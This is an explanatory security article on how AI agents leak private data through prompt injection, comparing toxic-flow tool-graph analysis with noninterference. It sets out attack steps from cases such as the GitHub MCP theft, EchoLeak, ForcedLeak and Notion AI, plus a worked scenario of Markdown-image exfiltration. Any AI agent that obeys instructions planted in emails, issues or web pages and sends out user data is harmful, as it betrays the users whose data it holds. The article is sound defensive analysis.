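# Data leaks from AI agents that a source-to-sink tool graph does not show

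## Agents, prompt injection and how data gets out

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task for a user. Tools are functions that do things like read mail, fetch a web page or add a calendar entry. The same agent often handles both the user's private files and text written by strangers, which makes exfiltration possible. Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. Some security scanners check for this risk before anyone runs the agent. They label each tool by what it can access, work out which sequences of calls are possible, and warn if a sequence leads from a stranger's text through private data to a tool that can send data out. This method catches a common class of leak but misses others, including some in which the agent never calls a tool that the scanner labeled as able to send data out.

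### Agents and tool servers

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe agents as hybrid software that combines ordinary programs with one or more language models. The user states a task, and the model picks a tool and fills in its inputs. The surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the model's context (the running text from which the model produces its next output), and the model picks again. Ordinary software mostly follows an order of steps that a programmer fixed in advance, but an agent's model chooses each step as it goes, so whatever it has just read can change what it does next. Kim and colleagues divide tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something, for instance by sending an email or writing a file.

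Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that it created the standard because every new data source had needed its own custom connector. A tool server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs, and the user's application can connect to many servers at once. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's developer kits in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier.

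Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host, which is the protocol's name for the application the user sees (developers often call it the client). But the host also combines what the servers return, so a mail server and a web server with no connection to each other can supply text to the same model, and the model can copy text from one to the other.

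Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can call them without the user naming them. It recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call. It also recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent exfiltration.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives everything in its context, including the user's request and any web page the agent has fetched, as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers put user messages and tool output in different tags and train models to obey the user and treat tool output only as information, which works much of the time.

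In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text into material the agent will read, and the model follows it as though it came from someone with the authority to give orders. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in his CV for the model to approve him. David C calls this indirect prompt injection because the candidate never has access to the system himself and only has to write something that it will process.

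The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he meant something different from jailbreaking, in which a person persuades a model to produce output that embarrasses its maker. The kind of injection that matters here harms the user.

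Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by putting the user's text in a slot that the database engine never executes, whatever the text contains. David C objects to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection because a language model has no such slot. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and distinguishes instructions from data only through patterns it has learned. He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a program with high privileges that an outsider with low privileges can trick into acting on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

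Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested for this confusion inside the models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activations, to recognise which tag a passage was under. The training passages were identical web text wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. The probes gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in the user's tag. Sounding like reasoning had much the same internal effect as being tagged as reasoning, and it outweighed the tag when the two conflicted.

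The same measure predicted how often data theft succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent exfiltrate data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most. This is a correlation, but in a separate test, Ye and colleagues reworded injected text to remove its characteristic style while keeping its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. These results suggest that tags do not work as a boundary.

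*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space with no enforced separation. The theorem does not rule out improvement in these models, or a future architecture that does enforce a separation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation as an open research problem and classes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that does not provide a hard boundary.

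Models have become better at resisting prompt injection, and Schneier (2026) reports one such improvement in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. But on 1 September 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher's page had got Anthropic's programming agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic replied that the agent was working as designed. David C seems right to advise designers to estimate the possible damage as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

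### The lethal trifecta

Some injected instructions may always get through, and what they can accomplish depends on the agent's tools. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together put an agent at risk of data theft: it has access to private data, text or images an attacker controls can reach the model, and it can communicate outward in a way that could carry the data off. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, and an attacker whose content never reaches the model cannot steer it. An agent that cannot send data out may still follow the attacker's instructions, but the attacker will not receive the data.

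One tool can supply all the ingredients. A mailbox holds private data, and it also holds untrusted text because anyone can write to it. If the agent can send mail too, a single account is enough for a leak. Willison particularly worries that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different makers. A vendor who learns of a leak in its own product usually blocks the route by which data gets out, but nobody is in a position to do that for a combination that a user put together.

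Willison has little faith in products that filter out malicious text. Their makers advertise that they catch about 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep rephrasing without limit. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* (2026), his running list of cases, he argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three ingredients, and that the route by which data leaves is generally the easiest to remove. After researchers at Zenity Labs showed that data could be stolen through a support ticket, the makers of the code editor Cursor instead advised users to use only servers that access trusted content. Willison thought this difficult because an attacker's text can get in by so many routes.

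Removing the ways data can get out requires first knowing all of them. Willison's description includes much more than the tools people would think of as sending messages. It covers any tool that can make a web request, whether to call another program or to load an image, and even a link that the user might click.

### A web address carries data

A request for a web page can carry information to the server. A web address names the server and what the visitor wants from it. The browser uses the server's name to connect, then sends the server the rest of the address. Someone who looks up a town on a weather site may request an address containing the town's name, which the site receives and needs in order to answer. Websites commonly keep the requested addresses in their logs, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains.

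This is harmless with a weather site. But suppose an attacker owns the server and the agent has the user's mail in its context. An injected instruction can lead the agent to request an address on that server with some private detail in the part that names the page. The attacker can then read the address in the server's log, even if the page doesn't exist. OpenAI adds that the user may never notice, because the request can happen in the background, such as when a program loads an embedded image or previews a link.

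This does not follow the division between retrieval and execution tools. A tool that fetches web pages would ordinarily count as a retrieval tool, because it collects information and doesn't change the user's files. But every time it runs, it also sends text to an outside server, and the model may have written that text.

Limiting an agent to a list of trusted sites does not reliably prevent leaks, and OpenAI gives two reasons. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a request to a trusted address can end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. A case in Willison's list points to a third weakness, which is that attackers can have accounts on a trusted service. Anthropic's Claude Cowork restricted outgoing traffic to approved domains, including the one for Anthropic's own API. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor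 showed that a prompt-injected agent could use that API to upload the user's files to an account the attacker controlled.

OpenAI's agent may load an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address in public. OpenAI reasons that if an address existed before the conversation, it is unlikely to contain anything from it. For other addresses, the agent tries a different site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI limits the guarantee to quiet leaks through the address itself, so it does not cover the content of the pages or browsing in general.

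### The GitHub case

The standard example of a complete theft dates from May 2025. GitHub is a site where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository and read its pull requests (proposed changes to the code). GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read and write repositories, issues and pull requests on its user's behalf. The server works with the rights of the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, and these include access to the private repositories.

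*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs (now part of Snyk), describes how an attacker can use an agent to leak data from private repositories. The attacker files an issue on the user's public repository, with instructions for the model in its text. The instructions have no effect until the user asks the agent to look through the open issues, which is an ordinary request. The agent fetches the issues, and the attacker's text enters its context. The agent follows the instructions by reading the private repositories and opening a pull request on the public repository that contains what it found. The attacker then reads the pull request, which is visible to anyone.

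Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs carried this out on demonstration repositories, using the Claude Desktop application and Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. The pull request exposed the names of private repositories and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers observe that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

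The theft was possible because of what the agent could do in one session with tools that worked as intended. Nobody had tampered with the tools, and the theft did not depend on a bug in GitHub's server, so GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. Willison called the problem the lethal trifecta in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a note on the finding, three weeks before his longer essay on the idea.

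Invariant Labs proposed a rule that would have stopped it, under which an agent may work with only one repository per session. The program that enforces the rule compares the repository named in each call with the one in earlier calls and blocks any change. This needs no judgement about the text, but a user whose task spans two repositories has to split it or give it up. Later, in August 2025, GitHub announced a narrower measure, which was to scan tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access credentials (GitHub, 2025). Such a scan would probably have let the salary and the plan to emigrate through, because neither is a credential.

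A labelled tool graph shows this leak correctly. The tool that reads issues is an untrusted source because it can return a stranger's text, the tool that reads private repositories is a private source, and the tool that opens pull requests is a sink, meaning that it can send data to an outsider. Nothing prevents the agent from calling them in that order, and toxic flow analysis, the graph method that Invariant Labs (2025) released two months later, flags this sequence. The graph works here because every step of the theft was a tool call within a single session, and the private words themselves went out through a tool meant for publishing.

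## What a labelled tool graph says and what it leaves out

A labelled tool graph consists of tools, their labels, and edges between them. A tool can have any combination of three labels (untrusted source, private source and sink), including none. An edge from tool A to tool B means that the agent can call B after A, so a path along the edges is a possible sequence of calls. A toxic flow is a path that passes through an untrusted source and a private source and ends at a sink.

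The labels are separate marks, not grades on one scale of secrecy. On a single scale, combined data takes the grade of its most secret part, and a stranger's text counts as public, the lowest grade. If that text is combined with a password, the result is marked secret and the record that a stranger wrote part of it is lost. *ACaM* (2026) describes an automated analyser for agents that, for this reason, tracks sensitive data flowing towards sinks separately from untrusted data flowing into the model's context, the agent's memory or its shared state.

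### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs published toxic flow analysis on 29 July 2025. An agent may combine its tools in any way at run time, so Invariant Labs argues that an analyst has to consider every possible subset of them. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps. The first is to build a graph of all the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, with notes on how far to trust each tool, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. The second is to find and score the sequences that would break security.

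The company's scanner applies this as a rule called TF001, or "Data Leak Toxic Flow". Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists the three roles that the rule requires:

- An untrusted content tool is one whose output could be malicious, such as a tool that fetches a web page someone else set up.
- A private data tool exposes private data to the agent, for example by reading a file on the user's machine.
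- A public sink tool lets the agent send information back to the attacker, either in a message or by making it public.

One tool can fill all three roles, and the attack works the same way as the GitHub theft. A companion rule, TF002, covers damage instead of leaks and requires only an untrusted source and a tool that can do something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money.

The scanner was first released as MCP-scan and is now called Agent Scan. According to Snyk, it searches the user's machine for agents' configuration files, connects to the tool servers listed there and retrieves the tools' descriptions. It runs some checks locally and sends tool names, descriptions and skills (packaged instructions that extend an agent) to Snyk for the rest. It does not store or log the contents or results of tool calls. The labels therefore depend on what a tool's maker wrote about it,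 not on what the tool did when an agent called it.

Invariant Labs calls the method hybrid because it can also use data captured while monitoring agents in production. Such data could correct a wrong label based on a tool's description, though it covers only what agents have done so far. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* also proposes guardrails, which compare a planned sequence of calls with the findings and can block it. It counts the model's own response as a possible sink when an untrusted party is asking. A product that does all this may avoid some limits of a graph built from descriptions alone.

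Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an entry in the consultancy's survey of technologies, strongly encourages teams that work with agents to run this analysis and recommends Agent Scan. The entry had the cautious rating "Assess" in both November 2025 and April 2026.

### From a path search to a checklist

Searching a graph for paths is useful when some paths are impossible, but in an ordinary agent every path is possible. Every tool result goes into the model's context, so data from any tool can reach any tool the agent calls later. The model can also call the tools in any order, so every tool has an edge to every other tool and to itself.

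A toxic flow exists whenever an agent has at least one untrusted source, one private source and one sink, because it can call them in that order. If any of the three labels is missing, no sequence of calls can include it, so there is no toxic flow. The path search therefore gives the same answer as checking whether all three labels occur. There is also no need to check every subset of the tools, because adding a tool never removes a label, so if any subset is dangerous, the whole set is too.

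Edges matter when a program outside the model restricts the order of tool calls. For example, a program that disabled every sink once the agent had read a stranger's text would remove the edges that toxic flows need. Without such a program, the graph mainly adds detail to a yes-or-no answer about whether the agent has a dangerous combination of tools. It identifies the tools in each combination, and Snyk suggests ranking the combinations by factors such as the kind of data, the ease of the attack and the nature of the sink.

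### An office assistant with six tools

An example agent handles mail, files and messages for one employee. A scanner that read the descriptions of its six tools could reasonably label them as follows.

| Tool | What it does | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | Returns the employee's mail, which may come from anyone | Untrusted source, private source |
| search_files | Returns passages from the employee's documents | Private source |
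| read_contacts | Returns names and addresses from the employee's contacts | Private source |
| fetch_page | Returns the text of a web page; its description calls it read-only | Untrusted source |
| save_note | Saves a note; all notes load at the start of every session | None |
| post_to_channel | Posts a message to a chat channel that outsiders can read | Sink |

If a finding is one choice of tool for each role, this agent has 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 findings. In one of them, a stranger's web page leads the agent to search the employee's files and post what it finds. In another, read_inbox fills two roles, because one email contains the attacker's instruction and the rest of the mailbox contains the private data. Of the 64 subsets of the six tools, 22 contain a toxic flow, and all 22 include post_to_channel.

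The obvious remedy, removing post_to_channel, follows Willison's advice to block the route by which data leaves. The count becomes 2 × 3 × 0 = 0, so TF001 no longer applies. But the agent can still read the employee's mail, files and contacts and take in strangers' text. Private data can still leak through the remaining five tools, by routes that this graph does not contain.

### Noninterference

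Judging whether a count of zero is right requires a definition of a leak that does not depend on tools or their labels. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) provides one, called noninterference. The paper models a system as a machine with several users. Each command changes the machine's state, and each user sees output that depends on that state. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

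Their formal definition compares two histories. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with all of group A's commands deleted. Let view(*w*, *b*) be what user *b* sees after *w*. Group A does not interfere with group B if

view(*w*, *b*) = view(purge(*w*), *b*)

for every sequence *w* and every user *b* in B. Goguen and Meseguer give a version of this for particular commands, with a file as the example. Suppose the commands that create, change or delete the file do not interfere with a certain user, and the file did not exist at the start. The system will then always tell that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone has done to it since.

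In *A Type-Based Approach to Program Security*, Volpano and Smith define noninterference to mean that a program's output at one level of secrecy never changes when only inputs at higher levels change. For an agent, the private data changes while the user's request, the attacker's text and everything else stay the same. If V(*x*) is everything an outside observer sees when the private data is *x*, noninterference requires that V(*x*) = V(*y*) for all *x* and *y*. Because a language model's output is usually partly random, V(*x*) for an agent has to be the probabilities of the different things the observer might see.

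For example, suppose the observer owns a web server and sees only its request log. The log leaks information about the employee's mail exactly when different mail would have changed at least one of the agent's requests, whether or not any words from the mail appear in the log. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) similarly describes confidentiality as a guarantee that an attacker cannot infer secret input from the output he observes.

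The definition compares runs, so the log of a single session cannot show that an agent satisfies it. The log does not record what the observer would have received if the private data had been different.

The definition also depends on listing everything the observer can see. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function covers all the information the system gives to users. They do not try to describe the ways users can presumably get information outside the system. If an analyst leaves a channel out of V, a proof of noninterference does not rule out leaks through it.

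Noninterference is a stricter standard than TF001, which concerns attacks. Suppose the employee's company keeps post_to_channel and instead removes read_inbox and fetch_page. There are again no findings, since 0 × 2 × 1 = 0, but the agent might still post a private file by mistake, which is a leak under noninterference. Noninterference also forbids the agent to post a private file even when the employee asks it to. A usable policy therefore has to allow declassification, the deliberate and authorised release of private data.

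### Soundness

An analysis is sound if it misses no real leak within its stated model, though it may raise false alarms. According to the abstract of a talk at SPLASH (2016), a programming conference, "sound" has almost the opposite meaning for analyses of a running program, where it usually means that every warning is true. Analyses that are sound for a restricted version of a programming language are typically not sound for the full language, according to the same abstract.

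The labelled tool graph contains every leak if two assumptions hold. The first is that the labels are correct. The second is that in every leak one tool brings in the attacker's text, one brings in the private data and one sends that data out, though a single tool may do more than one of these jobs. Any such leak uses a tool with each label, and the graph allows calls in any order, so it contains the leak's sequence of calls.

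A labelled tool graph produces false alarms. Goguen and Meseguer complained in 1982 that methods based on what could potentially flow where usually assume that if data can go from A to B and from B to C, it can go from A to C. The analyst then has to check many cases that cannot occur. A graph in which every tool connects to every other is an extreme example. The office assistant would have six findings even if it posted only when the employee asked it to.

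False alarms are at least visible, but a count of zero looks the same whether or not an assumption has failed. Research on Android apps gives some idea of how much a graph can differ from a running program. *Where Call Graphs Fall Short* (2026) compares the graphs that analysis tools built from real apps with recordings of the security-sensitive methods that the apps called. On a common set of 261 apps, the graphs from FlowDroid, a well-known tool for detecting leaks, contained a median of 36.8% of the recorded methods. Graphs from another tool, Gator, contained a median of 95.6%. A missing method does not prove that an analyser would miss a leak. But the tools could read these apps' code, whereas an agent's sequence of calls is not written down in any code.

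### Wrong labels

An agent can leak data even when its graph shows no toxic flow. This happens if a label is wrong, if the graph omits part of the system, or if no tool label can describe that kind of leak. Each of these causes needs a different repair.

Correcting a label is the easiest repair. The tool fetch_page is labelled only as an untrusted source, but the web addresses it requests can carry private data out. Once fetch_page is also labelled as a sink, the assistant without post_to_channel has 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 findings again.

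Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, applied almost the same three labels to 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers. A language model labelled each tool after reading its description and input specification along with those of the other tools on its server, and three reviewers checked the labels. The reviewers judged 85.5% of the model's labels correct, and the model found 98.0% of the labels they thought it should. The reviewers also worked from the descriptions, so these figures show that a model can read a description well but don't show whether the description mentions everything the tool does.

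Zhao and colleagues then ran the tools. Based on the descriptions, 5,666 tools had seemed risky, and the tests confirmed 1,062 of them. The rest were not necessarily mislabelled, since some tools depended on outside resources that the researchers did not control. A more serious limitation is that they tested each tool only for the abilities its description had suggested, so the tests could not reveal missing labels.

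Missing sink labels seem likely. Tests confirmed that 487 tools could bring in outside text, but only six of them were also labelled as sinks, meaning tools that can send data out. Zhao and colleagues use a tool that fetches a web address as an example of a source, and reserve the sink label for tools that can send or publish arbitrary text. An analyst who followed these examples would probably label fetch_page only as a source, although it also needs the sink label.

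Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the untrusted source label more closely in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*. Their program, MCPSEC, uses a language model to work out where an attacker's text could enter a tool and whether it would survive into the output, given only the tool's name, description and input specification. In controlled tests, the researchers confirmed that 95 of 177 tools from 20 widely used servers could pass an attacker's text to the model. MCPSEC had flagged 94 of these, at an average cost of $1.65 per server.

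An agent that used the same language model but did not trace the data step by step found 81. Most of the tools it missed belonged to workplace services such as GitHub and Slack. It had treated actions such as merging a pull request or looking up a user's profile as trusted. But the results of these actions can include a title or a biography that an outsider wrote, so even a tool meant mainly to change something can be an untrusted source.

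Descriptions were a worse guide to exactly what a tool returns. Reviewers who saw only the descriptions found MCPSEC's attack scenarios plausible for 85.3% of the 143 tools it flagged, but for only 73.4% after they read the source code. Their agreement with MCPSEC on whether a tool's output could contain free text fell from 86.7% to 62.9%. Often a tool returned only an identifier, a count or a status code, so its output could not contain an instruction.

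Descriptions can therefore be a good way to find untrusted sources, if the analyst accepts false alarms. However, Zhang and colleagues could not safely test every tool, so some of the 82 they did not confirm may be vulnerable. They also did not study sinks, and the office assistant's count of zero depends on a sink label.

### Missing parts of the system

Correct labels do not help when a leak involves something other than a tool. The chat window that displays the agent's answer may request an image automatically. A note the agent saves in one session can bring a stranger's instruction into the next, which a single-session graph does not cover. The employee might click a link, or another agent might pass on what it was given. To include these leaks, the analyst has to add a node, a time step or a party to the model. The definition of noninterference is already broad enough for this, because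 Goguen and Meseguer intended it to cover systems with manual components as well as computers.

Some researchers have built larger graphs. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SCAN-MCP, which looks for dangerous combinations of tools in the source code of MCP servers. It extracts the code behind each tool, and a language model identifies the tool's sources and sinks. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model then checks whether the first could pass data to the second through something they share, such as a file, a database record or an environment variable. It also checks whether the first could create a condition the second needs in order to work.

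These edges are informative because SCAN-MCP does not connect every tool to every other. On a sample of 100 servers, it rejected 79% of the 9,871 edges it considered. Ordinary program code then searches the remaining edges for chains of up to four tools. Each chain must start with a tool that takes in untrusted input and end with one that can affect the server or expose it to the network.

Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. It produced 27,123 reports, 8,422 of which involved a chain of tools. These reports are unconfirmed and cover many kinds of security flaw, including ways to run an attacker's commands, so the totals are not counts of data leaks. The researchers checked all 150 reports from the sample of 100 servers by hand in an isolated test environment. They confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved a chain of tools.

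They also ran the last tool of each of the 19 confirmed chains by itself, and the harmful effect never occurred. This is good evidence that some flaws exist only in combinations of tools, although the chains came from just nine servers.

SCAN-MCP is not sound, and its filters remove some real flaws. When the researchers turned the filters off, the number of reports on the same 100 servers rose from 150 to 519, and the number of confirmed flaws rose from 124 to 168. The filters had removed 325 reports that nobody could confirm, but also 44 real flaws. This may suit a team with little time to check reports, but a server with no reports could still be unsafe. An agent may also be able to follow some of the rejected edges in practice, because the model can copy text from any result into any later call.

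SCAN-MCP's graph also leaves out much of the system around the agent. Its nodes are the tools of one server, and Zha and colleagues leave chains across servers to future work. If the office assistant got its mail, web and chat tools from three different servers, SCAN-MCP would analyse three separate graphs, and none would contain the path for stealing mail through a chat channel. The graph has no nodes for the client, the user or other agents either. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a graph that includes prompts, memory and other agents, so at least some of these omissions can be fixed.

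### Leaks that labels on tools cannot express

The graph would not show some leaks even if every label were correct and no part of the system were missing. A label describes what a tool can do, but a leak may depend on why the agent used it. Suppose the office assistant can request only two fixed pages on an outsider's server, and an injected instruction makes it choose between them based on whether the inbox contains a job offer. Neither address contains text from the employee's mail, but the outsider can tell whether there is an offer by checking his server log to see which page was requested. This is an implicit flow, in which private data determines which action the agent takes but does not appear in the action itself.

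The analyst could label the page-fetching tool as a sink. The graph would then flag this agent, but also one that always requests the same page and reveals nothing. Without the label, it would flag neither. The two agents can have the same tools and labels, and differ only in whether the choice of page depends on the mail.

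## Images and link previews that the client fetches

An agent can leak private data without calling any tool that sends it. If the model writes an answer that contains a web address, the client (the program that shows the answer to the user) may automatically contact that address to load an image or build a link preview. Any private data in the address then reaches the server's owner, as it would if the agent had fetched the address with a tool. A tool graph has no node for this step, because writing an answer is not a tool call.

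Clients load images because models usually format their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks for headings, bold type and links. A Markdown image is written as a caption followed by a web address, and the browser has to request the image from that address to show it. Willison calls data theft through such requests Markdown exfiltration.

The office assistant can leak this way after its owner has removed post_to_channel, when the labelled graph counts no toxic flows:

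1. An outsider sends the employee an email containing an injected instruction.
2. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the agent calls read_inbox.
3. The outsider's email enters the model's context along with the rest of the mail, including a message from the employee's doctor.
4. The model writes the summary and, following the injected instruction, adds an image. The image's address is on the outsider's server and includes a detail from the doctor's message.
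5. The chat page displays the answer, the browser requests the image, and the outsider reads the detail in the server's log.

The agent made one tool call, to read_inbox, which only reads mail. Labelling fetch_page as a sink would not reveal this leak, because the agent never called fetch_page. An assistant with read_inbox as its only tool would leak in the same way. The leak also violates noninterference, because a different message from the doctor would have produced a different request in the outsider's log.

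Snyk suggests treating the model's response as a possible sink when an untrusted party is asking. That would not help here either, because the person asking is the employee.

### Who makes the request

In this example, the employee's own browser contacts the outsider. Desktop programs that display web content can do the same. The client's maker has some control over this, because a web page can restrict which hosts the browser contacts.

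Many people talk to agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram, which show a preview under a link with the page's title and perhaps a thumbnail. Something has to request the page to get these. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* pointed out in February 2026 that this is the same type of request a click would cause. A link that would otherwise leak data only if the user clicked it can therefore leak data as soon as the agent's message arrives, even if the model doesn't write an image.

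PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed to this in its default Telegram configuration. PromptArmor also set up a website where people can test other combinations of agent and app. The site records each preview request, the data in it, and the program that sent it, such as Slack's or Telegram's preview bot.

A trusted server can also relay requests to an attacker's server. Some services accept a web address and fetch its contents, for instance to make a preview or search for similar pictures. The browser contacts only the trusted service, which then contacts the attacker's server. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery when an outsider chooses an address that the server should not have fetched.

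These differences determine which defences can work. A rule in the employee's browser can block a direct request to the attacker, but not one from a messaging company's servers. A rule that permits the trusted service also permits the request that starts the relay.

### From the first demonstrations to EchoLeak

Roman Samoilenko showed in 2023 that images could carry data out of ChatGPT, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the same kind of leak in Microsoft's Bing Chat. Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address the problem, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger's write-up of a 2026 conference talk. Fixes for Claude, Bard (now Gemini), GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and many other products followed. Rehberger still considers this kind of leak one of the most common security flaws in AI applications.

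EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, shows how an attack can get past several of the resulting defences. Copilot answers questions using an employee's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against real victims. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published material, without reproducing it.

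The attacker only had to send an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that email, Copilot put private details into an address in its answer. Microsoft had three defences against this:

- A classifier looked for prompt injections in incoming text. It missed this one because the email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual Markdown notation for a link, but not an alternative that puts the address on a separate line. The same alternative worked for images, which made a click unnecessary.
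- The browser would load images only from a list of approved hosts. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that fetched previews was, and it served as the relay.

The employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the Bing Chat demonstration two years earlier. EchoLeak is still more informative than the early cases because it had to overcome these defences.

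### Removing images from the answer

A client can remove images from the model's answer before displaying it. This works only if the filter recognises everything that can make a browser send a request, not only images.

In autumn 2025, Rehberger noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot had started to display small web pages inside the chat. The preview removed ordinary image tags, but the pages' style sheets could still load background images and fonts from outside servers. Rehberger found both gaps by having Copilot look for ways to load outside material.

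The preview was hidden by default, but an injected instruction could make Copilot open it. In one demonstration, a user opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting to Copilot. Copilot searched the user's mail, and the contents of an email went out in a request for a font. Rehberger reported the flaw on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 5 March 2026.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported in November on a flaw, since patched, in a similar feature, ChatGPT's preview of web pages. The flaw let an attacker's content bypass the restrictions of Lockdown Mode and take data from the user's chats.

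Reddy and Gujral recommend allowing a small set of safe formatting and dropping everything else, which is more robust than trying to list every dangerous element. Their suggested set includes plain images, so they expect the filter to fail against images that load automatically unless something else restricts where the images come from.

Even a complete filter can act too late. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. The attack began when an employee clicked a link to Microsoft's genuine site. The link contained the attacker's instruction where a search query would normally go, and Copilot carried it out with the employee's access to mail and files.

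Microsoft disabled images in Copilot's answers by marking the finished answer so that the browser would treat it as plain text. But Copilot displays an answer while the model is still writing it, so the browser requested the image, and sent the data out with the request, before the safeguard took effect.

In the demonstration, the stolen data was an email's subject line, which can contain a login code. Microsoft patched the flaw in early June 2026, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*. Varonis advises vendors to clean the output as the client displays it, not afterwards.

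Asking the user for permission can fail for the same reason. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes how a poisoned CV led the assistant in Notion, a program for shared documents, to insert an image into a hiring tracker. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site, but by then it had saved the edit and the browser had sent the document's contents, including candidates' salary expectations, to the attacker. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025, and the service that handled Notion's bug reports closed the report as not applicable. Notion fixed the flaw on 7 January 2026, the day PromptArmor published its findings.

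### Lists of allowed hosts

A content security policy is a list that a website sends to the browser with a page, specifying which hosts the page may load each type of material from, such as images, fonts or scripts. The browser refuses to contact any other host for that material. In one respect this is a stronger defence than a filter, because the browser enforces the list whatever the model writes.

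The policy's list of allowed sources still has to be correct. Embrace The Red reports that Copilot's policy differed between the sites that hosted Copilot, and that its font entries were even more permissive than its image entries. Some entries contained the usernames of individual employees, who may have added them for their own use. Rehberger concluded that the policy was not a reliable security boundary in Copilot. He sees a similar problem for companies that sell chat widgets for other people's websites. If a widget relies on the surrounding page's policy, its safety depends on the customer, who may not know this.

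ForcedLeak was a data leak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. An outsider could put an injected instruction in the description field of a public enquiry form on a company's website. When an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, its answer contained an image whose address included the email addresses of other potential customers. The leak depended on an outdated allowlist entry. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces the report by Noma Security, which discovered the flaw.

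Salesforce's policy should have stopped the browser from sending the data to an outsider's server. But one domain on the policy's list of trusted domains had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The browser then treated Noma's server as a trusted host and sent it the data.

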